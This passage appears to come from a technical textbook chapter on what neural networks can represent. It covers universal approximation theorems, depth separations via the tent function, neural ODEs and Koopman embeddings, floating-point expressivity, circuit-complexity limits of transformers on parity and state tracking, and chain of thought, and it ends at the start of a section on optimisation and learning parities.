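The approximation error depends on the architecture the engineer picks before training, and more examples can't reduce it. For example, the perceptron, introduced in 1958, is a single unit that outputs 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. It can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, because no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Three perceptrons can compute it if one checks whether at least one input is 1, another whether at least one input is 0, and the third whether both of their outputs are 1.

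### The universal approximation theorem

Combining simple units works far more generally. A feedforward network passes numbers through its layers in one direction (transformers have further limits of their own). With one hidden layer of m units, it computes

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x + b_m)

Here x is the list of d inputs. Training adjusts the numbers a, w and b, while the activation function σ stays fixed. Common choices for σ are the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

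In 1989, Cybenko proved a universal approximation theorem for this kind of network. Suppose that σ is continuous, tends to 0 on the far left and tends to 1 on the far right. Then for every continuous target f on inputs between 0 and 1, and every ε > 0, there are a number of units m and a set of weights such that

|F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region

Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, describe how others extended the result. Funahashi proved a similar theorem in the same year, as did Hornik and colleagues. In 1991, Hornik showed that any continuous, bounded and non-constant σ works. In 1993, Leshno and colleagues showed that a continuous σ works if and only if it is not a polynomial. A polynomial σ fails because adding more units never raises the degree of the output above that of σ. A sum of cubic units, for example, is always a polynomial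 of degree 3 or less.

Cybenko's proof works by contradiction and doesn't build a network, but with one input we can easily see why the theorem holds. A very steep sigmoid is almost a step, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. A step at 0.25 minus a step at 0.75 gives a bump that is 1 between those points and 0 elsewhere. This bump is the target in the pressure example, so two step units are enough to represent it. For a more complicated target, we can divide the range into m equal cells and use m steps to make F equal to f at the left end of each cell.

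The remaining error depends on how steep f is. The Lipschitz constant C is the largest factor by which f magnifies a change in its input, so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y| for all x and y. Each cell is 1/m wide, so within a cell f differs from its value at the left end by at most C/m. An error of ε therefore needs no more than C/ε units, rounded up. With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is 200 units.

### What the theorem leaves out

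The theorem covers only a bounded region of inputs. Outside that region, a network made of steps stays constant after its last step, and a ReLU network eventually follows a straight line. Either can closely match a sine wave between 0 and 10, but both will become inaccurate for inputs far enough outside that range.

Discontinuous targets are another gap. A network with a continuous activation function has a continuous output, so where the target jumps from 0 to 1, the output must be off by about 0.5 or more somewhere nearby. For targets with finitely many output values, Cybenko proved the weaker guarantee that a network can keep the error to at most ε except on a region of volume at most ε. In the pressure example, this region could be thin strips around 0.25 and 0.75. But if a controller holds the pressure close to 0.25, most readings may fall inside the strip there.

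The theorem also allows the hidden layer to be as wide as necessary. If all the layers are narrow, extra depth can't always compensate. Hanin and Sellke showed that ReLU networks with d inputs and one output are universal only if their hidden layers can have at least d + 1 units. A network with ten inputs and at most ten units in each hidden layer can't approximate some continuous targets, however many layers it has.

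Finally, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It gives neither a method for finding them nor the number of units a particular target needs.

### The cost of many inputs

The number of units the construction with cells needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With a spacing of 0.1, one input gives 10 cells and ten inputs give 10^10. Halving the spacing for ten inputs multiplies that number by 1,024. In general, with d inputs and cells with sides of length δ, the construction requires on the order of (1/δ)^d units. No engineer could build such a network for a camera image, so if a network of practical size works, the target must have some structure that allows fewer units to represent it.

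One such structure is smoothness. A theorem by Kohler and Langer, which Mukherjee and Talukdar present, gives ReLU networks an error proportional to M^(−2p) when the layers are about M^d units wide. Here M sets the network's size, d is the number of inputs, and p is roughly the number of derivatives that the target has, with p = 1 for a target that is only Lipschitz. With ten inputs, making the error ten times smaller takes 100,000 times as many units if p = 1, but only ten times as many if p = 5.

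These rates describe how the size grows, but they are a poor guide to the size itself. For ten inputs and p = 5, the theorem's formula gives about 34 trillion units per layer even for M = 2, the smallest value it allows. The theorem proves that this many units are enough, but far fewer may be needed.

Barron found a different condition in 1993. His theorem treats the target as a sum of waves. Multiplying the size of each wave by its frequency and adding up the results gives a number B. If all the inputs lie within a distance r of the origin, then for every m there is a network with one hidden layer of m + 1 sigmoidal units for which

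average squared error ≤ 4r²B²/m

The number of inputs doesn't appear in the exponent. With r = 1 and B = 10, about 40,000 units bring the average squared error down to 0.01, whether there are ten inputs or a thousand.

The number of inputs can still matter through r and B. If each input ranges from −1 to 1, the farthest corner is √d from the origin, so r² = d and the number of units grows in proportion to d. For a single wave, B equals the frequency, so a ripple ten times faster needs 100 times as many units under this bound. Nobody can calculate B for an unknown target, so an engineer who relies on Barron's theorem needs a reason, usually from physics, to believe that the target has no strong, fast ripples.

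Composition can reduce the number of cells even further. Suppose a target combines its ten inputs through nine functions of two inputs each. At a spacing of 0.1, each function has 100 cells, for a total of 900 instead of 10^10. The spacing may have to be somewhat finer, because each function can multiply the errors of earlier ones by up to its Lipschitz constant.

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem states that any continuous function of d inputs can be built exactly from sums and one-input functions. With ten inputs, the construction uses 210 inner functions and 21 outer ones. This decomposition doesn't necessarily make the target easier to approximate, because the inner functions are generally not smooth and can be as hard to approximate as the target itself. Recent networks called Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn one-input functions directly. Mukherjee and Talukdar write that nobody yet has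 a definitive answer on whether these networks are more efficient than ordinary ones.

### Depth and the tent function

Composition also explains what extra layers can do. The standard example starts from a tent-shaped function on the numbers between 0 and 1:

τ(x) = 2x if x ≤ 1/2, and 2(1 − x) if x > 1/2

The tent map has two straight pieces. Applying it twice gives four, because each half of the range goes through the whole tent. Applying it k times gives 2^k pieces.

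Two ReLU units compute one tent, since τ(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2) for every x between 0 and 1. A network with k hidden layers of two units each therefore computes the whole function. In a network with a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, and 2^k pieces have 2^k − 1 bends between them:

| Tents composed (k) | Straight pieces | Units in k hidden layers | Minimum units in one hidden layer |
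|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

A smaller network with one hidden layer can't even approximate the tent function closely. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proves this by counting how often a function crosses the value 1/2. The tent function with k = 20 crosses it 2^20 times, dividing the input range into 1,048,577 intervals that alternate between low and high. A network with 1,000 units has at most 1,001 straight pieces, so it crosses at most 1,001 times. Between crossings, the network stays on one side of 1/2 while the target alternates, so it is on the wrong side throughout at least 49.9% of the intervals, which is about as bad as guessing.

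The general theorem shows that for every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that differs by at least 1/64 on average from every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a newer version in which the deep network needs only on the order of k² layers and the average difference is at least 1/32.

A few extra layers weaken the obstacle considerably. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) describes a classification problem that an 86-layer network with two units per layer solves perfectly. The proof rules out two-layer networks with up to 524,288 units per layer, but it rules out eight-layer networks only up to 16 units per layer.

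Few engineering targets look like the tent function. With k = 20, a change of one millionth in the input can move the output from 0 to 1, and hardly any sensor is that precise. Depth doesn't help with patternless targets. Telgarsky shows that when there are enough points relative to a network's parameters and layers, the network will almost certainly get at least a quarter of randomly chosen labels wrong, even with the best possible weights. For smooth targets, Kohler and Langer's theorem shows that wide networks of moderate depth can reach the same accuracy as narrow, very deep ones. The tent function is therefore a good reason to try more layers when the target repeats an operation many times, but it doesn't show that deeper networks are always better.

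### Models of physical systems

When the target is a physical system, engineers often build the laws of motion into the architecture. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, uses a network f to compute how fast the state h changes:

dh/dt = f(h, t), with h(0) = x

A numerical solver follows the state h(t) from time 0 to time T. The output is h(T), usually passed through a linear layer. If f is reasonably smooth, two different trajectories can never be in the same state at the same time, because the equation would then give them the same past and future.

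Neural ODEs cannot represent some very simple targets. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019) considers a system whose state is a single number and which takes −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. One trajectory starts below the other and ends above it, so the two must meet, which trajectories of an ODE cannot do. When the researchers trained a neural ODE on this task, it sent every input to 0, which gave the lowest squared error it could achieve. Residual networks are similar but move the state in separate jumps, so they can represent the swap by having one point jump over the other.

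With two inputs and a linear output layer, the model can't exactly separate a disc from a ring around it. The solver can bend and stretch the plane but not tear it, so the ring always surrounds the disc. In training, the model learned to approximate this target by squeezing the disc through gaps between the sampled points of the ring. But the number of solver steps nearly doubled, and points outside the training set could end up in the wrong place.

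The remedy is to add dimensions in which trajectories can avoid each other. For the swap, add a second number a that starts at 0, and let the equation rotate the plane by half a turn:

dh/dt = −πa, da/dt = πh

Starting from (x, 0), the state at time t is (x cos πt, x sin πt), so at t = 1 it is (−x, 0). Halfway through, the points that started at x = 1 and x = −1 both have h = 0, but one has a = 1 and the other a = −1, so they never meet.

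Dupont and colleagues found that adding dimensions also helped on real images. With the same number of parameters, it raised test accuracy from 96.4% to 98.2% on handwritten digits (MNIST), from 81.0% to 83.5% on house numbers (SVHN) and from 53.7% to 60.6% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it also roughly halved the number of evaluations of f needed to reach the same training loss.

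*Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) argues that the extra dimensions aren't always necessary. If f changes with time and there are at least two dimensions, trajectories can pass through the same point at different times, and the paper concludes that such models can separate the disc from the ring. That may work for any finite sample of points, but the map from starting states to final states is continuous and reversible, so a complete ring would still enclose the disc.

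In a physical system, crossing trajectories are often a sign that a variable is missing. A thrown ball passes the same height going up and coming down, so determining what it does next takes its velocity as well as its height. *On Second Order Behaviour in Augmented Neural ODEs* (2020) proves more generally that if the law of motion is smooth and doesn't change with time, trajectories can't cross at an angle once the state includes enough derivatives. An engineer can therefore plot the recorded states and look for crossings before choosing a model.

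If the added numbers start at 0, they can't always make up for a missing measurement. If a recording starts with the ball at a height of one metre, the model starts from (1, 0) whether the ball is rising or falling, so it predicts the same motion in both cases. *Augmenting Neural Differential Equations to Model Unknown Dynamical Systems* (2020) reports this limitation and overcomes it with a second network trained to choose the starting values from the data.

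### Linear models of nonlinear systems

Linear equations are much easier to predict and control than nonlinear ones, so engineers often look for new variables z = F(x) in which a nonlinear system becomes linear:

dz/dt = Az

Such a change of variables is called a Koopman embedding when F is one-to-one, so that z determines the original state. For example, the system dx/dt = x − x³ has equilibria (states where it stays at rest) at −1, 0 and 1, and it approaches 1 from any positive starting value. For positive x, the variable y = 1/x² − 1 obeys dy/dt = −2y exactly. But y becomes infinite at x = 0, so this embedding can't cover all three equilibria.

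Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) prove in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* that no other choice of continuous variables would do better. In this example, the proof relies on the fact that when a linear system's solutions stay bounded, two solutions that start close together stay close, up to a fixed factor. A solution that starts just above x = 0 begins near F(0) and approaches F(1), while the solution at x = 0 stays at F(0). Because the first solution can start arbitrarily close to 0, F(1) must equal F(0). The same argument applies to F(−1), so the linear model gives all three equilibria the same representation.

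The theorem applies to a connected region where all trajectories stay bounded and there are more than one, but only countably many, final behaviours, such as equilibria or repeating cycles. It rules out continuous, one-to-one linear embeddings for several textbook systems, including the chaotic Lorenz system and the Duffing system, which has two stable equilibria and an unstable one. If a machine can settle into separate "on" and "off" states, a linear model of this kind would merge them.

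More data makes the problem worse. Liu and colleagues show that if F distinguishes two of the final behaviours, it cannot fit the data exactly once the samples are dense enough and the intervals between them short enough. A constant F fits any data perfectly with A = 0 but contains no information about the system, so a low training loss isn't evidence of a good embedding.

A system with several isolated equilibria can sometimes have a smooth one-to-one linear embedding, although some researchers had claimed this was impossible. Arathoon and Kvalheim gave a smooth example with two equilibria, which works because some of its trajectories are unbounded. *Linearizability of flows by embeddings* (2023) gives exact conditions for such an embedding to exist, both for systems on a bounded region and for those that settle into one. In practice, an engineer can fit a separate linear model around each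 stable equilibrium or accept an approximate model and measure its error.

Control inputs add another restriction. *Differential Geometric Conditions for Koopman Linearizability of Control-Affine Systems* (2026) describes a result for embeddings whose variables include the original state. If the inputs can push the system in enough directions, such an embedding exists only when the system is already linear, apart from a constant term.

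### Constraints built in by design

A linear embedding is one constraint that the architecture imposes on every model in the class. Another is monotonicity, which means that the output never falls when a certain input rises. An engineer can guarantee this in a ReLU network by allowing only non-negative weights on every path from that input to the output.

A true constraint reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose an alarm should sound above some unknown pressure, and the sensor has 1,000 possible readings. The bound for finite classes was about 1,770 examples for choosing among all the intervals on such a sensor. If the model can only represent alarms that sound above a threshold, about 1,000 candidates remain, and the bound for the same accuracy and confidence falls to about 1,150. The constraint also rules out some dangerous mistakes, such as an alarm that stops when the pressure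 rises further.

But if the alarm should sound only between 0.25 and 0.75, no monotone model can represent the target. The best one is the threshold at 0.25, which has an approximation error of 0.225 in the original pressure example. Before imposing a constraint, an engineer should therefore have a physical reason for it that holds over the whole operating range, and check the data for clear violations. Training an unconstrained model for comparison is also useful, though this can't reveal violations where there is no data.

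### Networks in floating-point arithmetic

The theorems above assume exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. A network can't get closer to a target than the nearest number the computer can store. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) shows that ReLU and step networks can reach this limit.

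Newer results are stronger. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that floating-point networks can exactly match any rounded target, even a discontinuous one, on inputs between −1 and 1. This is possible because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs in that range.

The result holds even for networks without a real activation function, which in exact arithmetic could compute only linear functions plus a constant. Rounding makes these networks nonlinear. For example, the common 16-bit format can represent only even whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. If a network adds 2,048 to x and then subtracts it again, the output changes in steps, so x = 1 becomes 0 and x = 1.5 becomes 2.

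Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, extend this to nearly the whole range of storable numbers. Four layers are enough, and the result allows for small inaccuracies in how software computes the activation function. It covers most common activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The main requirement is that the first layer can produce different outputs for any two different inputs. Cosine doesn't meet this requirement because it is so flat near 0 that, in the setting they study, rounding gives 0 and the smallest positive number the same output.

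These theorems have little bearing on networks of practical size. The construction by Hwang and colleagues resembles a lookup table, with detectors for individual boxes of inputs. The 16-bit format has 30,721 numbers between −1 and 1, so ten inputs have more than 10^44 possible combinations. A class that can represent every function also does not help with learning, because by the no-free-lunch argument the training data then do not constrain the outputs for unseen inputs at all.

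The arithmetic does matter when an engineer moves a trained network to different hardware. In the 16-bit format, (2,048 + 1) + 1 is 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) is 2,050. Graphics processors may add numbers in different orders, so a network with the same weights can compute slightly different functions on two machines. The 2026 theorem shows that a suitable network exists for each order of addition, but not that one network works for every order.

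Rounding can also make a network's computed gradients fail to reflect how strongly its output responds to each input. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, prove that a network can have almost any chosen outputs together with almost any chosen gradients, as computed by the usual software. A network could give the right answer everywhere while the software computes a gradient of zero. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but an engineer who uses gradients to find which inputs matter can guard against it by changing the inputs slightly and comparing the outputs.

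## What transformers can and cannot compute

The networks discussed so far take a fixed number of input bits, and a large enough one can represent any function of those bits. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, uses the same weights for inputs of any length. It can therefore represent a target only if one set of weights gives the right answer at every length.

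### A forward pass

The input is a sequence of n tokens, such as words or single characters. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a positional encoding, which depends on the token's position in the sequence. Every layer then updates all n vectors.

The update begins with attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at each position i, the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Position i gives position j the score

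sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d

where d is the length of the key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing e^(sᵢⱼ) by the sum of e^(sᵢₖ) over all positions k. Position i then receives the weighted average of the values. Most layers compute several such averages side by side, in separate "heads". Finally, a small feedforward network processes the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model reads its answer from the last position.

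All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a model with 40 layers performs 40 rounds of communication whether the input has ten tokens or 100,000. A longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps. Models that generate text use causal masking, which lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions.

Researchers test what a fixed number of rounds can achieve with a few standard tasks:

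- parity: does a string of bits contain an odd number of ones?
- majority: are more than half of the bits ones?
- bracket matching: does every bracket have a partner, as in (()()) but not in)( ?
- state tracking: after a series of swaps, which object is where?
- graph reachability: given a list of one-way links, is there a path from node A to node B?

Parity is also the smallest case of state tracking. If each 1 swaps two cups and each 0 leaves them alone, the cups end up swapped exactly when the number of 1s is odd.

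### Hard attention and AC0

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. AC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by constant-depth circuits made of NOT gates and of AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input length n.

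Neither parity nor majority is in AC0. To compute parity, a circuit that takes the OR of several ANDs needs a separate AND for every input with an odd number of ones, or 524,288 ANDs for 20 bits. Adding levels reduces the number of gates needed, but at any constant depth it still grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

In a transformer with hard attention, each head copies the value from the single position with the highest score instead of averaging. Hao, Angluin and Frank proved that such transformers solve only problems in AC0, even if they store numbers with unlimited precision. The proof replaces each layer with a circuit of fixed depth, and because the number of layers is also fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth. Parity and majority are not in AC0, so no choice of weights lets a hard-attention transformer compute either one for inputs of every length.

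Softmax attention has the same limit if the model stores every value in a fixed number of bits. Averaging over n positions requires giving each one a weight of 1/n. With eight binary places, the smallest positive weight is 1/256, so 1/n rounds to 0 once n exceeds 512.

Transformers with hard attention can check whether brackets match if the nesting depth has a fixed limit. Without that limit, the task includes comparing two counts. If we add n opening brackets before a string of n brackets and n closing brackets after it, the brackets in the new string all match exactly when the original has as many opening brackets as closing ones. AC0 circuits can't check whether those two counts are equal.

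Positional encodings can also change what a transformer can compute. Yang, Chiang and Angluin showed that transformers with hard attention, causal masking and no positional encoding can recognise the order of events but can't count modulo a number, so they can't tell whether an input has an even number of tokens. With an encoding that marks odd and even positions, they can tell from the mark on the last token.

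### Soft attention and TC0

If the number of bits of precision can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can average over the whole input. Doubling the input from 65,536 to 131,072 tokens might then raise the precision from 16 bits to 17. Averaging makes it easy to compute majority, which is whether more than half the input bits are ones. A single attention head gives every position the same weight, so the last position receives the fraction of ones. The model subtracts 1/2 + 1/(4n), where n is the input length, and checks whether the result is positive. For 100 input bits, the result is 0.0075 with 51 ones and −0.0025 with 50.

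Several proofs show that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision solve only problems in TC0. This circuit class adds majority gates to AC0. Circuits can use majority gates to build threshold gates, which check whether a weighted sum exceeds a given number.

Parity is in TC0. Let gate k output 1 if the string contains at least k ones. If there are s ones, gates 1 to s output 1 and the others output 0, so the sum

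g₁ − g₂ + g₃ − g₄ + …

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. One more threshold gate reads off the answer. For 20 bits this takes 21 gates, compared with more than half a million for the circuit of ANDs.

The way hard attention handles ties can change what a transformer is able to compute. If attention averages over all the positions that share the highest score, instead of picking one, the transformer can compute majority by giving every position the same score. Its upper bound is then TC0 instead of AC0.

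TC0 is only an upper limit on what transformers can compute, so a task's membership in TC0 doesn't prove that a transformer can do it. Li and colleagues showed that transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input. A real model's vectors have a fixed length, so someone still had to find a construction to show that a transformer can compute parity.

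### How many layers parity needs

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a transformer with one layer cannot compute parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity this is n, because every flip changes the answer. For majority it is only about 0.8√n, because a flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied. With 10,000 bits, the average sensitivity is 10,000 for parity and about 80 for majority.

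In a one-layer transformer, the weight that the last position gives to an earlier position depends on the earlier position's bit but not on the other earlier bits. Each head's output is therefore one sum divided by another, and every earlier bit adds a separate term to both sums. The rest of the calculation has a fixed size, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of bounded degree. Kane had already proved that the sign of such a polynomial has an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n, which is far below n for long strings.

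This proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture. It allows unlimited precision, any fixed number of heads and any positional encoding, but it assumes the model stays the same size at every input length.

Two layers can be enough, though the known constructions rely on awkward assumptions. Chiang and Cholak encoded position i as i/n, which requires knowing the input length n in advance. Yang and colleagues avoided this, but they used hard attention and a normalisation step without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. A three-layer construction from 2025 doesn't work with causal masking.

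Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoid all of these assumptions with a four-layer model that uses softmax, works with or without causal masking and doesn't require the length in advance. Suppose a string contains 37 ones. At the last position, the model computes a number that encodes this count, then puts nearly all its attention on position 37. The positional encoding contains −1 at odd positions and +1 at even ones, so the model retrieves −1 and outputs that the number of ones is odd.

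The hard part is making position 37 score clearly higher than positions 36 and 38. The construction splits the string into a fixed number of interleaved parts, each with relatively few ones, and finds the parity of every part in parallel. It also uses positional encodings that grow like i^10, where i is the position. At position 10,000 this is 10^40, more than the usual 32-bit format can store. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist in exact arithmetic, but not that a practical number format could hold them or that fewer than four layers would fail under the same conditions.

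### C-RASP programs

Circuit classes are most useful for showing that a task is impossible. For positive results, researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate directly into causal softmax transformers. As Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, a C-RASP program stores counts and yes-or-no values at each position. It can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy some condition. The transformer does this by giving equal attention weight to all positions so far.

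For brackets of one type, a program needs only a few lines:

- opened = the number of "(" so far
- closed = the number of ")" so far
- bad = closed is greater than opened
- accept if opened equals closed and the number of bad positions so far is 0

The string `())(` has two opening and two closing brackets, but its third position is bad because two brackets have closed by then and only one has opened. The program therefore rejects it.

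No C-RASP program computes parity. In a string of only ones, every test of the current token gives the same result at each position, so a count of those results either stays at zero or rises by one with each token. Any comparison of such counts eventually stays true or stays false, and so does anything the program builds from it. But the parity of a string of ones changes with every added token. Giving the program a test for whether a position is odd or even wouldn't help, because the same argument works for strings with a 1 at every second position.

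The four-layer transformer gets around this by using a count it has just computed to choose where to attend, an operation C-RASP lacks. Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP needs programs of exponential size for one retrieval task that softmax transformers solve efficiently. The lack of a short C-RASP program is therefore weak evidence that no suitable transformer exists, though a working program does prove that one exists.

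The verdicts on majority and parity, for models that must work at every length, are:

| Assumptions | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, one position per head | Impossible | Impossible |
| Softmax, fixed precision | Impossible | Impossible |
| Softmax, exact arithmetic, one layer | Possible | Impossible |
| Softmax, exact arithmetic, four layers | Possible | Possible |
| C-RASP program | Possible | Impossible |

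### Tracking more than two objects

Threshold circuits of constant depth can still track the arrangement if there are three or four objects instead of two cups. Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs and a depth proportional to log n. NC1 includes all of TC0, and most researchers believe it is larger. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps. Graph reachability is at least as hard, so it would be impossible for such a transformer too.

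More layers would help, because one round can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, the next can combine those results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps, and each doubling of the input adds one round. Altabaa and colleagues cite a general result by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky: if many machines with limited memory can solve a problem in R rounds of exchanging messages, a transformer can solve it with a number of layers proportional to R.

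Padding means adding blank tokens to the input, which gives the model more positions but no more rounds. If padding lengthens the input from n to n³ tokens, the length is still polynomial in n, so a model with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0. But padding can help when combined with depth. For reachability, each round can double the length of the paths the model has found, so ten rounds cover a graph of 1,000 nodes. The simplest way to do this uses one position for every group of three nodes, which is a billion positions for that graph.

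### Chain of thought

A language model can also take more sequential steps by writing them down, which is called chain of thought. After each forward pass, it appends a token to its input and runs again. To find the parity of 1011, it can write the parity so far after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step requires only the previous answer and the next bit. It can similarly track five objects by writing the new arrangement after each swap.

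The number of steps determines how far this raises the limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the following results for transformers with logarithmic precision. The results in the two middle rows are for attention that averages over tied positions.

| Steps written for n input tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All that take linear time, none that need more than quadratic time |
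| Polynomial in n | Exactly those that take polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a computer can solve |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because there are few possible transcripts. If the model writes ten bits for an input of 1,024 tokens, it can produce only 1,024 different transcripts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one in which every bit matches what the transformer would have written, and use its answer.

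With more steps, the model can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the model writes records one symbol and one movement along the tape. The transformer can't store the whole tape, but it can add up the movements to find the machine's current place, look for the last step at which the machine was there, and read the symbol written then.

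The same results show that some problems need long transcripts. Softmax transformers with fixed precision remain within AC0 even if they write a number of tokens proportional to log n, so they need more tokens than that to compute parity. A linear number of steps is too few for the problems that provably take more than quadratic time. Bavandpour and colleagues have calculated the minimum number of steps for a range of natural problems, assuming hard attention.

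In practice, this makes the output format part of the model class. A transformer that must answer with a single token can represent fewer functions than the same transformer allowed to generate intermediate tokens first. If a task has many dependent steps, the number of tokens the model can generate before answering may matter more than its number of parameters.

### Recurrent and state-space models

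A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a stored state. One bit of state is enough for parity, and tracking the order of five objects takes only 120 states. But each update depends on the previous one, so training can't process all positions at once. State-space models avoid this with a linear update, h ← ah + b, where a and b may depend on the current token. Such a model can compute parity by starting with h = 1, keeping b = 0, and using a = −1 for each 1 and a = 1 for each 0, so that the sign of h gives the parity. A model that allows only positive values of a can't flip the sign. If the state is a list of numbers, each with its own factor a, a layer only has to compute sums and products of the factors, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. A fixed number of such layers therefore can't track five objects if TC0 differs from NC1, and the same is true of transformers.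 Replacing the separate factors with full matrices removes this obstacle, because a matrix can represent any swap, but it requires more computation.

### Limits that depend on a conjecture

The impossibility results in the table of majority and parity have been proved without assuming any conjecture, as has the result that transformers with logarithmic precision stay within TC0. But nobody has proved that state tracking or reachability lies outside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that we don't even know whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

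A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have to show that some problem in NC1 can't be solved by threshold circuits of any polynomial size and constant depth. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) proved the best lower bound for circuits of depth two, about n^2.5 gates, in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*. In August 2026, *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR* (2026) still listed a much weaker result as a goal, proving that TC0 doesn't contain all of NQP, a class even larger than NP.

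AI systems have settled many old problems in complexity theory, but there is no report that they have settled whether TC0 equals NC1. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI had released by 7 October, has no heading for TC0 and NC1. It does include work on depth-three circuits and on the average sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions, the quantity used in the one-layer parity proof. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP differs from VNP, a result about circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

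Results are arriving so quickly that anyone who relies on the conjecture should check its current status. Widely trusted conjectures can also turn out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which researchers had used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof about VP and VNP raised it to 96%.

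### Whether the limits matter at practical lengths

The impossibility results concern models that must work at every length, but every deployed model has a maximum input length. At a fixed length, the limits need not apply. For example, a one-layer transformer can compute parity for strings of exactly 100 bits. Attention computes the fraction of ones, and a feedforward network with about 100 ReLU units maps 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on to alternating 0s and 1s. Similarly, 17 rounds of combining pairs are enough to compose 131,072 swaps, and large models have dozens of layers. So even a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would not show that a particular model must fail within its maximum length.

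However, the theorems show which solutions need more resources as inputs grow, and this can matter at ordinary lengths. The one-layer parity network needs different weights for each length and about twice as many units each time the length doubles. Precision becomes a limit at even shorter lengths. In a string of 10,000 bits, the share of ones is 0.7 if there are 7,000 and 0.7001 if there are 7,001, and the common 16-bit format rounds both to the same number. A test on strings of 100 bits would not reveal this problem.

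When Altabaa and colleagues compared seven of these theories with trained models, predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy. If theory predicts that a task is hard, an engineer should measure accuracy at increasing input lengths, up to the longest the component will receive. If accuracy falls, the component can write out its intermediate steps or hand that part of the task to ordinary code.

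## Checking that training finds a solution the model contains

A proof that suitable weights exist, such as the one for parity and four-layer transformers, doesn't show that training will find them. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly, and these rates together make up the gradient. The algorithm then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. If it stops short of the best fit, the shortfall is called optimisation error.

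Van Wesel and Goodloe mention one obstacle, a local optimum, where every small step increases the loss. Some targets cause a different problem, which is that the gradient contains almost no information about them. Parity is the standard example.

### The gradient for an unknown parity

Suppose each input is a string of 50 random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones at certain positions is even or odd. The learner isn't given those positions, and there are 2^50 possible sets of them, or about 10^15.

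The earlier checks would all pass. The inputs determine the label, so the irreducible error is zero. A hidden layer of 50 ReLU units can represent any of these parities. Sixty random examples are almost always enough to identify the target, because any two parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so the probability that at least one wrong parity fits all 60 examples is below 2^50 × 2^−60, or about 0.1%. A computer can find the right positions in a fraction of a second by treating the examples as equations and eliminating the unknowns one at a time.

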